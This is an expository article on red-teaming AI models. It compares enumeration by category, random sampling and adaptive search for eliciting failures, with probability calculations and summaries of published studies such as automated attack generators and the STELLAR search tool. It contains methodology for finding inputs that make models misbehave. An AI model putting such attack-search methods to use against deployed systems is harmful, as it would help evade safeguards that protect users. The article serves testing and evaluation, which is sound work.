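# Category-by-category testing and adaptive search for AI model failures

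## Two ways to search for a model's failures

Red teaming is the practice of searching for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as a systematic process in which dedicated people or teams look for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. It grew out of software testing and cybersecurity, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as a pillar of AI risk assessment. The same document reports that human experts and attack programs consistently get harmful behaviour out of the most advanced models, and that red teams still miss vulnerabilities. It is therefore fairly easy to find some failure, but harder to decide where to look next and to know what remains unfound.

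In each test, a generator, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, writes an input, and the target, the model or agent under test, responds. A judge then decides whether the response breaks a stated requirement, which counts as a failure. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes how models fill all three roles in automated red teaming. The budget is the number of tests the tester can run, or the money or time available for them. The failure rate, which red-teaming papers usually call the attack success rate, is the share of tests that the judge marks as failures.

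That rate is only as accurate as the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the criterion a tester cares about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response violates company policy, from the judge that stands in for it. The judge is often a poor substitute, so a difference between two failure rates can come from the judges as easily as from the models.

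Testers cannot try every possible input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10^80 different strings of twenty words, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. Conversations of several turns add many more possibilities. Most models' outputs are also partly random, so one good response to an input does not guarantee another. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs therefore has to rely on a sample, which may miss failures.

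### Failures and failure modes

A failure mode is a group of failures with a shared cause or pattern. For example, an agent might compute a total and stop without saving the report its instructions require, then later run a database query and stop before exporting the result. These are two failures but one failure mode, so the tester learns of no new weakness from the second. If the agent tries to save the report and hits a write error, the file is also missing, but the cause and the repair are different.

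*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of a model and its supporting software on tasks built from ten benchmarks. It collected 1,244 failures and grouped them by cause into 536 described failure modes. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. The number of modes depends partly on the grouping method, because a stricter setting for how far a group must stand apart from its neighbours can split one broad mode into several narrow ones. Comparing two searches by the number of modes they find is therefore fair only if the same grouping procedure is used for both.

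### Four aims

Testers search for failures with different aims, and the most modest is to find any failure at all. Engineers who test cars and aircraft in simulation call this falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding one disturbance that makes the system violate its specification. The search can stop as soon as it finds one.

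To find the worst failure, the tester also needs a scale for ranking failures and a judge that does more than answer yes or no. Testers can choose different scales. Corso and colleagues rank failures by their probability in the real environment and look for the most likely one. A chatbot's developer might care more about the most harmful failure, which could be very improbable.

A developer who wants to repair a model will usually want as many failure modes as possible. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, offer one way to score a search with this aim. Let K be the number of modes found and n_k the number of failures found in mode k, and choose a cap m. The score is then

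U = min(n_1, m) + min(n_2, m) + … + min(n_K, m).

Each further example of a failure mode counts as supporting evidence, up to the cap. Beyond the cap, only failures in other modes raise the score.

The remaining aim is to estimate how often users will encounter failures. Deliberately difficult tests can make this estimate misleading, because it requires tests that resemble what users send. Kaur (2026) calls this condition distributional validity in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A search that optimises for failures does not necessarily meet it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that such a search can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice while missing other failures.

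In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting how often a model would misbehave after release at OpenAI. One used a uniform sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cutting each off after a user's message and having an unreleased model write the next reply. The other used prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused misbehaviour before. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the uniform sample predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The selected prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. The uniform sample also made errors. For one kind of misbehaviour, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2.

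### Enumeration, adaptive search and the random baseline

In enumeration, the tester fixes a list of risks or input types before testing begins, along with the number of tests for each category. The tester then runs every test, regardless of the early results. Two lists, such as risks and writing styles, can be combined into a grid, and the tester works through its cells in the same way.

In adaptive search, the tester uses earlier results to choose the next test. In *ProbeLLM*'s definition, the tester has a history H_t of inputs and verdicts after t tests, and a policy π uses that history to pick the next input, written x_(t+1) ~ π(· | H_t). The policy can be a crude rule, such as returning to the topic with the most failures so far. It can also be a language model trained on its own successes, or one of the bandit methods that statisticians developed for choosing among options with unknown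 payoffs.

Random sampling is the baseline for both methods. The tester draws inputs from a fixed distribution, without setting quotas for categories or learning from earlier results. Corso and colleagues call random search the naive approach and warn that it becomes inefficient, or even hopeless, when failures are rare. It is still harder to beat than it sounds, and software-testing researchers developed a theory of partition testing to explain when dividing inputs into categories improves on it.

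Two projects from 2022 established the practice for language models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. The workers got a few example topics and otherwise chose their own. They produced 38,961 attacks, and about 50 people wrote some 80% of them. Some workers, who were paid by the task, filled in one template again and again. Reviewers who rated a sample of the attacks often disagreed on what counted as success (their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Nobody had tried to elicit harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". They noted that a red team could instead work through a taxonomy of attack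 types, and suggested that combining the two approaches might be worthwhile.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used a language model as the generator and a classifier trained to detect offensive text as the judge. The generator first wrote half a million questions without feedback, which amounts to sampling at random from the questions it tends to produce. The target chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them, a total of 18,444 failures. The team then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive setting, the failure rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the generator had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The trained generator found failures more than ten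 times as often as the untrained one, but it was probably worse for surveying the chatbot's weaknesses.

### A worked example

The two strategies can produce different results. Suppose a model's inputs fall into ten equally large categories and the tester can run 1,000 tests. The model fails 30% of tests in category A, 10% in B, and 1% in each of the other eight, but the tester does not know these rates.

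Under enumeration, the tester runs 100 tests in every category. In the adaptive search, the tester runs 10 tests in each category, finds that the model fails most often in A, and runs the remaining 900 tests there. With only 10 tests per category, B would show more failures than A about 7% of the time, but the figures below assume that the tester picks A. For n tests with failure rate p, the expected number of failures is n × p, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

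| Category | Enumeration: tests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Adaptive: tests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30%) | 100 | 30 | about 100% | 910 | 273 | about 100% |
| B (10%) | 100 | 10 | about 100% | 10 | 1 | 65.1% |
| Each of the other eight (1%) | 100 | 1 | 63.4% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |

Enumeration should produce 30 + 10 + 8 × 1 = 48 failures, and the expected number of categories with at least one failure is 1 + 1 + 8 × 0.634, or about 7.1. The adaptive search should produce 273 + 1 + 8 × 0.1, or about 275 failures, in 1 + 0.651 + 8 × 0.096, or about 2.4 categories. It finds nearly six times as many failures as enumeration, in about a third as many categories. Random sampling across all ten categories gives almost exactly the same result as enumeration, 48 failures in about 7.1 categories, because the categories are equally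 large and a random sample draws about equally from each.

Which search is better depends on the tester's aim. Both run more tests than necessary for a tester who just wants to find any failure. The adaptive search's first 100 tests include at least one failure 99.6% of the time, so the other 900 are almost always unnecessary for this purpose.

Enumeration does much better on breadth if each category holds one failure mode. With a cap of five failures per mode, its *ProbeLLM* score is about 18, compared with about 6.8 for the adaptive search. But if category A contained dozens of unrelated weaknesses, running 910 tests there might reveal more modes than spreading the tests evenly. Enumeration also has a 37% chance of finding no failures in any given category with a 1% failure rate. By Kaur's calculation, getting that chance below 5% takes 299 tests. Running that many in each of ten categories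 would take three times the budget. Neither search tests categories missing from the list.

The table does not include severity, so it does not show which search is more likely to find the worst failure. If the worst failures are in one of the categories with a 1% failure rate, enumeration has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure in that category, while the adaptive search has less than a 10% chance. If they are extreme cases within A, the adaptive search is more likely to find them because it runs 900 extra tests there.

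Estimating how often users will meet failures also requires knowing how their requests divide among the categories. If requests spread evenly, the true failure rate is 4.8%, which matches enumeration's 48 failures in 1,000 tests; the adaptive search's raw rate of 27.5% is far too high. If instead 1% of requests fall in A, 1% in B and 98% in the other eight, the true rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.01 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%, and both raw rates are too high. The tester can correct them by weighting each category's measured rate by its share of requests. But the adaptive search runs only 80 tests in the eight categories that receive nearly all the requests, compared with enumeration's 800. There is a 45% chance that those 80 tests find no failures.

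## Testing category by category

Enumeration begins with a list of categories, which a tester can take from a company's usage policy, a published taxonomy of harms or the tasks the model is supposed to do. Software engineers have worked this way for decades and call it partition testing. Strictly speaking, a partition divides all possible inputs into categories that do not overlap. Hamlet and Taylor explain in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) that a tester can base a partition on anything known about a program, including its requirements, its code and "the suspicions and fears of a programmer".

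The tester often crosses this list with others. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each input to a language model by its content, its style and any disturbance, such as a misspelling. For a car's navigation assistant, the content features include the type of venue, the cuisine and the minimum rating, and the style features include politeness and slang. One value for each feature defines a cell, such as a polite, correctly spelled request for an Italian bar rated 4. Some combinations make no sense, such as a request for a repair shop that specifies a cuisine, so the tester adds rules to exclude them.

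Each cell then needs tests. Sorokin and colleagues put the chosen values into a template, and a language model turns them into a sentence a driver might say, though a person could do this more slowly. The wording should vary within a cell because a model may handle one phrasing and fail on another. Once the judge has marked the answers, the tester reports the number of tests and failures in each category. An overall failure rate is not enough. In the ten-category example, it would be 4.8%, even though the model fails 30% of the time in one category.

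### What a fixed list offers

With a fixed list of categories, testers know how many attempts they made in each one, so they can report failures as a rate. Readers can also tell a category with no failures from one that nobody tested. If Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker tests had used a list with an entry for harmful code, testers would have seen the gap in the tests before they began.

It also makes scores comparable, because every model faces the same tests. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four vision-language models 1,500 questions about images, each in the same 441 versions. In most versions the image, the wording of the question or both were damaged. When both were damaged, Qwen2.5-VL answered 67.3% of the tests correctly and LLaVA 66.6%. Wan and Wang then looked at only the 141,396 cases in which all four models had answered correctly both on the original question and with each kind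 of damage separately. In these cases, Qwen2.5-VL failed 0.4 percentage points more often than LLaVA. Qwen2.5-VL had the higher average because it was better at the questions themselves, while LLaVA was slightly better at keeping its correct answers when both kinds of damage were combined. Wan and Wang could separate these two effects only because every model took the same tests.

After a model update, the tester can run the same list again to see which requests fail that passed before. Some results will change by chance, so it is worth repeating a changed test a few times before attributing the change to the update. Wan and Wang reran every test that two models had failed on inputs with both kinds of damage, and about 90% failed again. Of an equal number of matched tests that had passed, fewer than 1% failed when rerun.

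Old tests do lose value. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once developers have fixed the faults a set of tests was built to find, passing those tests is no longer much evidence about anything else. Sorokin and colleagues raise another problem for language models, which is that questions from public benchmarks may end up in a model's training data. A better score may then show only that the model was trained on the questions.

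### The cost of crossing lists

The number of cells is the product of the lengths of the lists. Sorokin and colleagues consider eight features, such as content, persuasion technique and rate of misspelling, with five values each, which gives 5^8 = 390,625 combinations. Testing each combination once, at five seconds per test, would take more than 20 days. One of their own navigation set-ups has 13 features and 11,664,000 combinations, which would take almost two years at the same speed.

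Running tests in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of model calls. One test per cell also reveals little, since a model that fails one time in ten in a given cell will usually pass. Testers who cross more than two or three lists therefore have to choose which cells to test and leave most of them empty.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two features, or any three, without including every combination of all the features. Its strength is the number of features whose combinations are guaranteed to appear. An array of strength two is also called a pairwise suite.

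*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the small example of a program that runs on three operating systems, with three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. Of the 36 combinations, 34 are possible, but nine tests are enough to include every possible pair of values. Fewer than nine would not be enough, because the operating systems and browsers alone form nine pairs and each test contains only one of them.

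The saving grows with the number of features. Eight features form 28 pairs, and with five values each there are 28 × 25 = 700 pairs of values. Every test contains 28 of these, so a pairwise suite needs at least 25 tests. For triples the minimum is 125. Real arrays are often somewhat larger than these minimums, but still far smaller than the full set of 390,625 combinations.

The method assumes that only a few features need to combine to cause a failure. If a program breaks whenever it runs with a particular browser and network, a pairwise suite is certain to include that pair. If the failure also requires a particular operating system and database, the suite may miss it. Qin and colleagues cite studies of fault reports from several software projects, in which testing all pairs would have exposed over 70% of faults and testing all triples about 90%. In another study, testing combinations of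 six was enough to expose nearly all faults.

Those figures come from conventional software, where a setting is either on or off and the same input gives the same result. There is less evidence for AI models. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) give the example of a system that detects road lanes in fog or with motion blur, but not with both together, and they try to predict the effects of such combinations. Three disturbances, each at six levels of severity including zero, give 216 settings: one with no disturbance, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. If the disturbances acted independently, the share of correct answers under a combination would be the product of the shares under each one. A model that is right 90% of the time under one disturbance, 80% under another and 70% under a third would be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three.

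The tester can check this against the 75 settings with two disturbances. Where the products are wrong, Arif and colleagues train a small statistical model on the results for one and two disturbances and use it to predict the rest. On five image and text classification tasks, it estimated overall accuracy under three or four disturbances with an error below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the target. The method is good for estimating an average, but it does not identify which inputs will fail, so many individual failures can go unnoticed even when the average is accurate.

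### What reduced suites miss

To find out what a reduced suite misses, someone has to run the full set at least once. Wan and Wang did this for their 1,500 questions. They damaged each image in five ways, including blur and heavy compression, and each question in five ways, including typing errors and odd spacing. Each kind of damage came in four strengths, so every question had 20 damaged images and 20 damaged wordings, which made 400 combinations. Two annotators checked 300 of the damaged questions and found that all of them kept their meaning.

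Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL correctly answered 540 and 658 questions, respectively, both in their original form and under each of the 40 single kinds of damage to the image or wording. Testing images and wording separately would have found no failures on these questions, yet the models failed 28.7% and 25.8% of them, respectively, under at least one combination. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when the image was slightly blurred and again when some letters in the question were wrong, but it answered "brown" with both changes.

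Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests on these questions failed. Both figures are correct, but the lower one counts responses and the higher one counts questions. A report that gave only the lower figure would make the models look much safer than they are for a user who keeps asking about the same thing under varying conditions.

Testing only the worst conditions missed some failures. Wan and Wang took the 25 combinations in which both kinds of damage were at full strength. Of the questions that passed all 25, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed at least one other of the 400 combinations. Running the 100 combinations in which both strengths were equal reduced these figures to 8.1% and 7.1%. This is partly because a stronger setting does not simply add to the damage done by a weaker one. A typing error at strength three may fall on an important word that the error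 at strength four misses.

They also compared several ways of choosing 25 combined tests for each question. A question is vulnerable if it passes every single-damage test but fails at least one combination. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions each method found.

| How the tester chooses 25 of the 400 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array, average of 64 designs | 53% | 57% |
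| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from three other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random choice but missed over 40% of the vulnerable questions. Each test had four features: the kind of image damage, its strength, the kind of wording damage and its strength. The arrays covered every pair of values from different features, but many failures depended on all four features. All 64 arrays met this pairwise guarantee, yet the share of vulnerable questions found for Qwen2.5-VL ranged from 41% to 61% depending on the array.

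The guarantee depends on how the tester describes the inputs. If a tester treats the damaged image and the damaged wording as two features with 20 values each, a pairwise suite has to include all 400 combinations. A tester who reports testing every pair may therefore have run 25 tests or 400 tests of the same thing.

The learned order did best. It ranked the combinations by how often the other three models had failed on them, using different images. This is still enumeration, because the order is fixed before the new model answers anything, but it requires results from earlier models. For 300 questions, checking a new model takes about 10,000–13,000 calls, including the tests of single kinds of damage. Building the history from three other models takes 327,000–420,000. The learned order makes sense for a developer who already has full results for earlier models, but much less for someone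 testing one model once.

Wan and Wang studied small models, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the exact percentages probably do not carry over to the largest ones. The judge also made some mistakes, and when the authors reviewed 71 of the failures, they upheld 57. The main finding still holds, because doubts about a fifth of the failures cannot explain so many vulnerable questions, and most of these questions failed under more than one combination.

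### How many tests a category needs

Suppose the model fails a share p of the inputs in a category. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants this chance to be no more than some small number α, so that a failure will show up with confidence 1 − α. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n ≤ α gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative. For a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 298.07, which rounds up to Kaur's 299 tests. Ten categories therefore need 2,990 tests.

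| Failure rate in the category | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Ten categories at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 290 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 29,950 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 299,560 |

When the failure rate p is low, 95% confidence requires about 3/p tests, so a failure ten times as rare requires ten times as many.

If the failure rate were 1% or more, all 299 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. After 299 passes, the rate may still be 0.5%, which could mean a great many failures for a popular product.

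The 95% applies to each category separately. If the model fails 1% of the time in each of the ten categories, the chance of seeing at least one failure in every category is only about 60%. Raising that to 95% takes 525 tests per category, or 5,250 altogether. An imperfect judge also increases the number of tests needed. If it recognises only 80% of failures, a true failure rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the tester needs 373 tests instead of 299.

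The formula also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the category. Three hundred versions of one template are not independent, because the model is likely to pass or fail most of them together. They may provide little more evidence than a single test.

When the lists are crossed, running 299 tests in each of the 390,625 cells would take about 117 million tests, or more than 18 years at five seconds each. Claims about single features need far fewer tests. A suite of 1,495 tests that uses all five values of every feature equally often contains 299 tests for each value of all eight features. The tester can then draw conclusions about misspelled requests in general, or polite ones in general. But each value occurs in 78,125 cells, so if a model failed every time in one of those cells, the suite would almost certainly miss it.

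### Does dividing the inputs help?

Testing category by category is worth the effort only if it finds failures that random sampling would miss. Software engineers long argued about whether it does. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two textbooks of the late 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" method, while the other recommended it for the final testing of a program.

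Two formulas make the comparison exact. Let θ be the failure rate over all inputs. With n random tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is

P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)^n.

Now divide the inputs into k categories, where category i has failure rate θ_i and receives n_i tests. The chance that every test passes is the product of the chances for the separate categories, so

P(by category) = 1 − (1 − θ_1)^(n_1) × (1 − θ_2)^(n_2) × … × (1 − θ_k)^(n_k),

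or, in shorter notation, 1 − ∏(1 − θ_i)^(n_i).

In the ten-category example, θ is 4.8%. Ten random tests have a 38.9% chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.952^10). Running one test in each category raises the chance to 41.9% (1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.99^8), an improvement of only three percentage points. With 100 tests, both methods find a failure more than 99% of the time.

Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos came to much the same conclusion in 1984, after simulating random testing and testing by category with equal numbers of tests. Testing by category was slightly better, but they concluded that random testing probably finds faults more cheaply if drawing up the categories costs a lot. Many of their colleagues had expected the systematic method to do much better. Hamlet and Taylor thought it "certainly counterintuitive that the best systematic method is little improvement over the worst", so they repeated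 the experiments with other settings and got similar results. Böhme (*STADS*, 2018) reports that later empirical studies have supported their view.

Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng explained why in 1991, in the first formal analysis. Dividing the inputs into categories helps when it concentrates the failures in some of them. Suppose a model fails on 10% of all inputs, and those inputs make up exactly one of ten equal categories. One test per category then always finds a failure, whereas ten random tests find one only 65% of the time. If the failures are spread evenly over the categories, the division makes no difference.

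Running the same number of tests in each category can also make failures harder to find. Suppose one category contains 91% of all inputs, nine others contain 1% each, and every failure is in the large one. If the overall failure rate is again 4.8%, the model fails on about 5.3% of the inputs in the large category. A tester who runs one test per category has a 5.3% chance of finding a failure. Ten random tests have a 38.9% chance, about seven times as high, because about nine of them land in the large category.

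Weyuker and Jeng proved that testing by category is always at least as good as random testing when all the categories are the same size and get the same number of tests. So a tester who plans to run 100 tests in a category can cut it into 100 equal slices and run one test in each without reducing the chance of finding a failure. Equal slices are easy to make for a numerical input but much harder for a category like "requests for medical advice".

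Hamlet and Taylor doubted that testers could find the ideal categories in practice. They call a category homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all its inputs or fails on all of them, so one test is enough. But to know that a category is homogeneous, the tester must already know how the program behaves on every input in it, which amounts to a proof and makes the test unnecessary. If the category is mixed, one successful test leaves the other inputs uncertain. After a failure, testers can always define a category that would have caught it, which Hamlet and Taylor compare to an archer painting the target where the arrow landed.

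They objected to the confidence people draw from a clean set of results, but they still thought narrow categories based on a definite suspicion were valuable for finding failures. If a programmer worries about a difficult part of the code, and the program usually fails there, testing that part as its own category will find the fault quickly and show where to repair it. An AI tester who suspects that a model gives worse medical advice in a particular language has the same kind of reason to test that language separately.

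### Sampling in proportion to size

The equal-size condition seldom holds, and T.Y. Chen and Y.T. Yu removed it in 1994. They proved that testing by category is never worse than random testing if each category gets tests in proportion to its size. The proof is short. Let w_i be the share of all inputs that belong to category i, so that the shares add up to 1 and category i gets n_i = w_i × n tests. The overall pass rate is the weighted average of the pass rates in the categories:

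1 − θ = w_1(1 − θ_1) + w_2(1 − θ_2) + … + w_k(1 − θ_k).

By the weighted mean inequality, a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. Therefore

∏(1 − θ_i)^(w_i) ≤ 1 − θ.

Raising both sides to the power n gives

∏(1 − θ_i)^(n_i) ≤ (1 − θ)^n.

The left side is the chance that testing by category finds nothing, and the right side is the chance that random testing finds nothing. The two are equal only when every category has the same failure rate.

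No other way of dividing the tests has this guarantee. If a category gets less than its share of the tests and contains all the failures, random testing is more likely to find one when failures are rare enough. Proportional sampling is therefore the safe choice for a tester who has no idea where the failures are. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's answers to related inputs agree as they should. Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody knows the right answer to any single input.

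Proportional sampling guarantees only a modest advantage over random testing, because both find the same expected number of failures, n × θ. The advantage is that it spreads the tests more evenly, so a sample is less likely to miss the weak categories by chance. With many tests, such misses are rare even under random testing.

Exact proportions are also possible only when each category's share is a whole number of tests. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving each category one test, then repeatedly giving the next test to the category with the fewest tests relative to its size, with ties going to the largest category. With ten tests and three categories whose sizes are in the ratio 1:1:2, the exact shares are 2.5, 2.5 and 5, and the procedure gives 3, 2 and 5. The category with two tests has slightly less than its share, so the proof no longer applies exactly, although the difference is small.

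A bigger difficulty for AI testers is defining a category's "size". The theory assumes a finite set of inputs that the tester can draw from uniformly. Nobody can count the possible requests for medical advice, so the tester has to measure a category by its share of some distribution, such as the requests that users send. The proof still works if the random sample and the draws within each category both come from that distribution. Chen and colleagues note that figures on real use may not exist for a new product, that they change over time, and that they vary between users.

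Proportional sampling also gives very few tests to rare categories. In a run of a thousand tests, a subject that makes up 0.1% of requests gets one, even if a failure there could kill someone. Purely random testing is no better, since it has a 37% chance of not testing the subject. Hamlet and Taylor therefore made an exception for catastrophic failures. These may be so rare that they appear only in use, when it is too late, and Hamlet and Taylor considered a category designed to find them "the only way to attack them". This seems to be the best argument for enumeration in AI safety. The theorems compare only the chances of finding at least one failure, so a rude answer counts as much as a dangerous one.

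### When random testing is cheaper

The comparisons so far give both methods the same number of tests, but a systematic test usually takes longer because someone has to analyse the system, draw up the categories and write an input that fits each one. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) asked how much longer it can take before random testing becomes the better use of time.

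The analysis assumes ideal conditions for the systematic method. Each category is perfectly homogeneous, so a single test settles it, and the systematic tester never tests the same category twice. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units. The aim is to settle categories that together contain a share x of all inputs.

Take k categories of equal size. The systematic tester needs about x × k tests, which take c × x × k units of time. The random tester wastes more and more tests on categories that are already settled, and after n tests can expect to have settled a share of about 1 − e^(−n/k). Reaching x therefore takes about −k × ln(1 − x) units. The two methods take the same time when

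c = −ln(1 − x) / x.

When the categories differ in size, the break-even cost can be higher. Böhme and Paul show that it cannot exceed

c = 1 / (ex − ex²),

where e is about 2.718 and x is at least 63%. To settle 90% of inputs, the limit is 4.09. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds, or random testing will be expected to get there sooner.

| Share of inputs to settle | Break-even cost, equal categories | Upper limit, categories of any size |
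|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37.2 |

When the tester wants to be thorough, the systematic method can be faster overall even if each test takes longer. Random testing makes quick progress at first and then slows down. Suppose there are 100 equal categories and each systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 80 units of time, random testing has settled 55% of the inputs and the systematic method 40%. Both reach 80% after 160 units, and from then on the systematic method is ahead.

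The results are similar when we count the errors found. Böhme and Paul consider a program with 1,000 equal categories, 15 of which contain an error. Again, a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, systematic testing has found 6 errors on average and random testing about 8. After 1,600 units, each has found 12.

These limits favor the systematic method, because no real category list is homogeneous. A language model may fail on some medical questions and answer others well, and may even give different answers to the same question, so a single test settles very little. The true break-even time per test could therefore be well below the limit in a given case. Böhme and Paul found in their own experiments that systematic tests often had to be significantly faster than the formula suggests.

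Analysis may also take more effort as the system grows. Böhme and Paul point out in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* that if it does, there is a program size beyond which random testing is generally more efficient. For AI models, the nearest equivalent of program size is probably the number of features a tester tries to control. But a developer can build a category list once and use it on many versions of a model, which reduces the effort per test, so a list that takes too much work for one evaluation may be worth building for ten.

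Böhme and Paul also tried a hybrid that starts with random tests, which are quick to run and find a lot early on, and switches to systematic tests when those are expected to discover more per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, it did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better. In practice, the tester has to track the rate of new discoveries to decide when to switch, so earlier results influence what to test next.

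## Adaptive search and why it repeats itself

Böhme and Paul's hybrid uses earlier results only to decide when to switch methods. After each round of tests, an adaptive search uses the judge's scores to update whatever generates the next tests.

Methods differ in what they update. Bandit methods keep a table of success rates for the options. Evolutionary search keeps a small set of tests, called a population, and combines and alters them to make new ones. Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights so that it becomes more likely to write tests like those that scored well.

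Many of these methods need more than a yes-or-no verdict, because even if the target passes the first hundred tests, the search depends on which of them came closest to failing. In their safety experiments with STELLAR, Sorokin and colleagues therefore had the judge score each response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) during the search and give a yes-or-no verdict only at the end.

### One generation of an evolutionary search

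To test a car's navigation assistant, STELLAR starts with requests based on 20 random combinations of features. Each of the assistant's answers gets two scores between 0 and 1. One measures whether the reply is relevant, brief and helpful about the next step. The other measures how well the suggested venue meets the driver's requirements, with the type of venue counting double. An answer fails if either score is below 0.75, so the search looks for low scores.

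A smaller version with three features, a population of two and only the second score shows how this works. The starting requests come from an example by Sorokin and colleagues, but the assistant's answers are hypothetical.

The first request is for an Italian restaurant rated 4, and the assistant scores 1 for finding one. The second is for a German bar rated 5, but the assistant suggests a German restaurant rated 5. The cuisine and rating are right but the venue type is wrong, so the score is (0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.

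The search then makes two new requests. Crossover swaps the cuisines, which gives an Italian bar rated 5 and a German restaurant rated 4. Mutation changes a feature at random and turns the German restaurant into a German bakery. The assistant finds the bakery but again suggests a restaurant instead of the bar. The search now has four requests for two places in the population.

| Request | Origin | Assistant's suggestion | Score | Survives? |
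|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian restaurant, rated 4 | Starting population | Matching restaurant | 1.0 | No |
| German bar, rated 5 | Starting population | German restaurant, rated 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Italian bar, rated 5 | Crossover | Italian restaurant, rated 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| German bakery, rated 4 | Crossover and mutation | Matching bakery | 1.0 | No |

Both survivors are requests for bars rated 5. The search has found a real weakness, but only a mutation can now bring back restaurants or bakeries.

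The full version narrows more slowly. Each of a request's 13 features has a 7% chance of mutating, so a new request gets about one random change. When requests rank equally, the search picks those whose pair of scores is unlike the others'. It also removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A population of differently worded requests for bars could still pass both checks.

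### More failures, but not always more kinds

Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random testing and with a covering array that included every combination of four features. In the safety experiments they also ran ASTRAL, an enumeration tool that combines safety categories with writing styles and persuasion techniques and balances its tests across the combinations (Ugarte, Valle and Parejo, *ASTRAL*, 2025). *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) reports using ASTRAL on that model before release, with 14 safety categories.

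Every method had the same time per run, two hours for the safety tests on six language models and three hours for navigation. Each run included about 1,000 tests. STELLAR found the most failures on every target, on average 2.5 times as many as the other methods and up to 4.3 times as many. In the safety tests, its failure rate ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B. ASTRAL beat random testing and the covering array on only two of the six models, which fits the older finding that dividing up the inputs often helps little.

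Some of STELLAR's lead may come from the judge's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini both scored the safety responses during the search and gave the final verdicts. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge, was only 0.79. The search moves towards whatever the judge marks as unsafe, including safe responses marked that way by mistake.

To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the methods, grouped similar tests, and calculated the share of groups in which each method had found a failure. The results for the safety experiments were much less favourable to STELLAR.

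| Target | STELLAR | Random | Four-way covering array | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 79% | 89% | 89% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 92% | 90% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 89% | 88% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86% | 91% | 91% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 93% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

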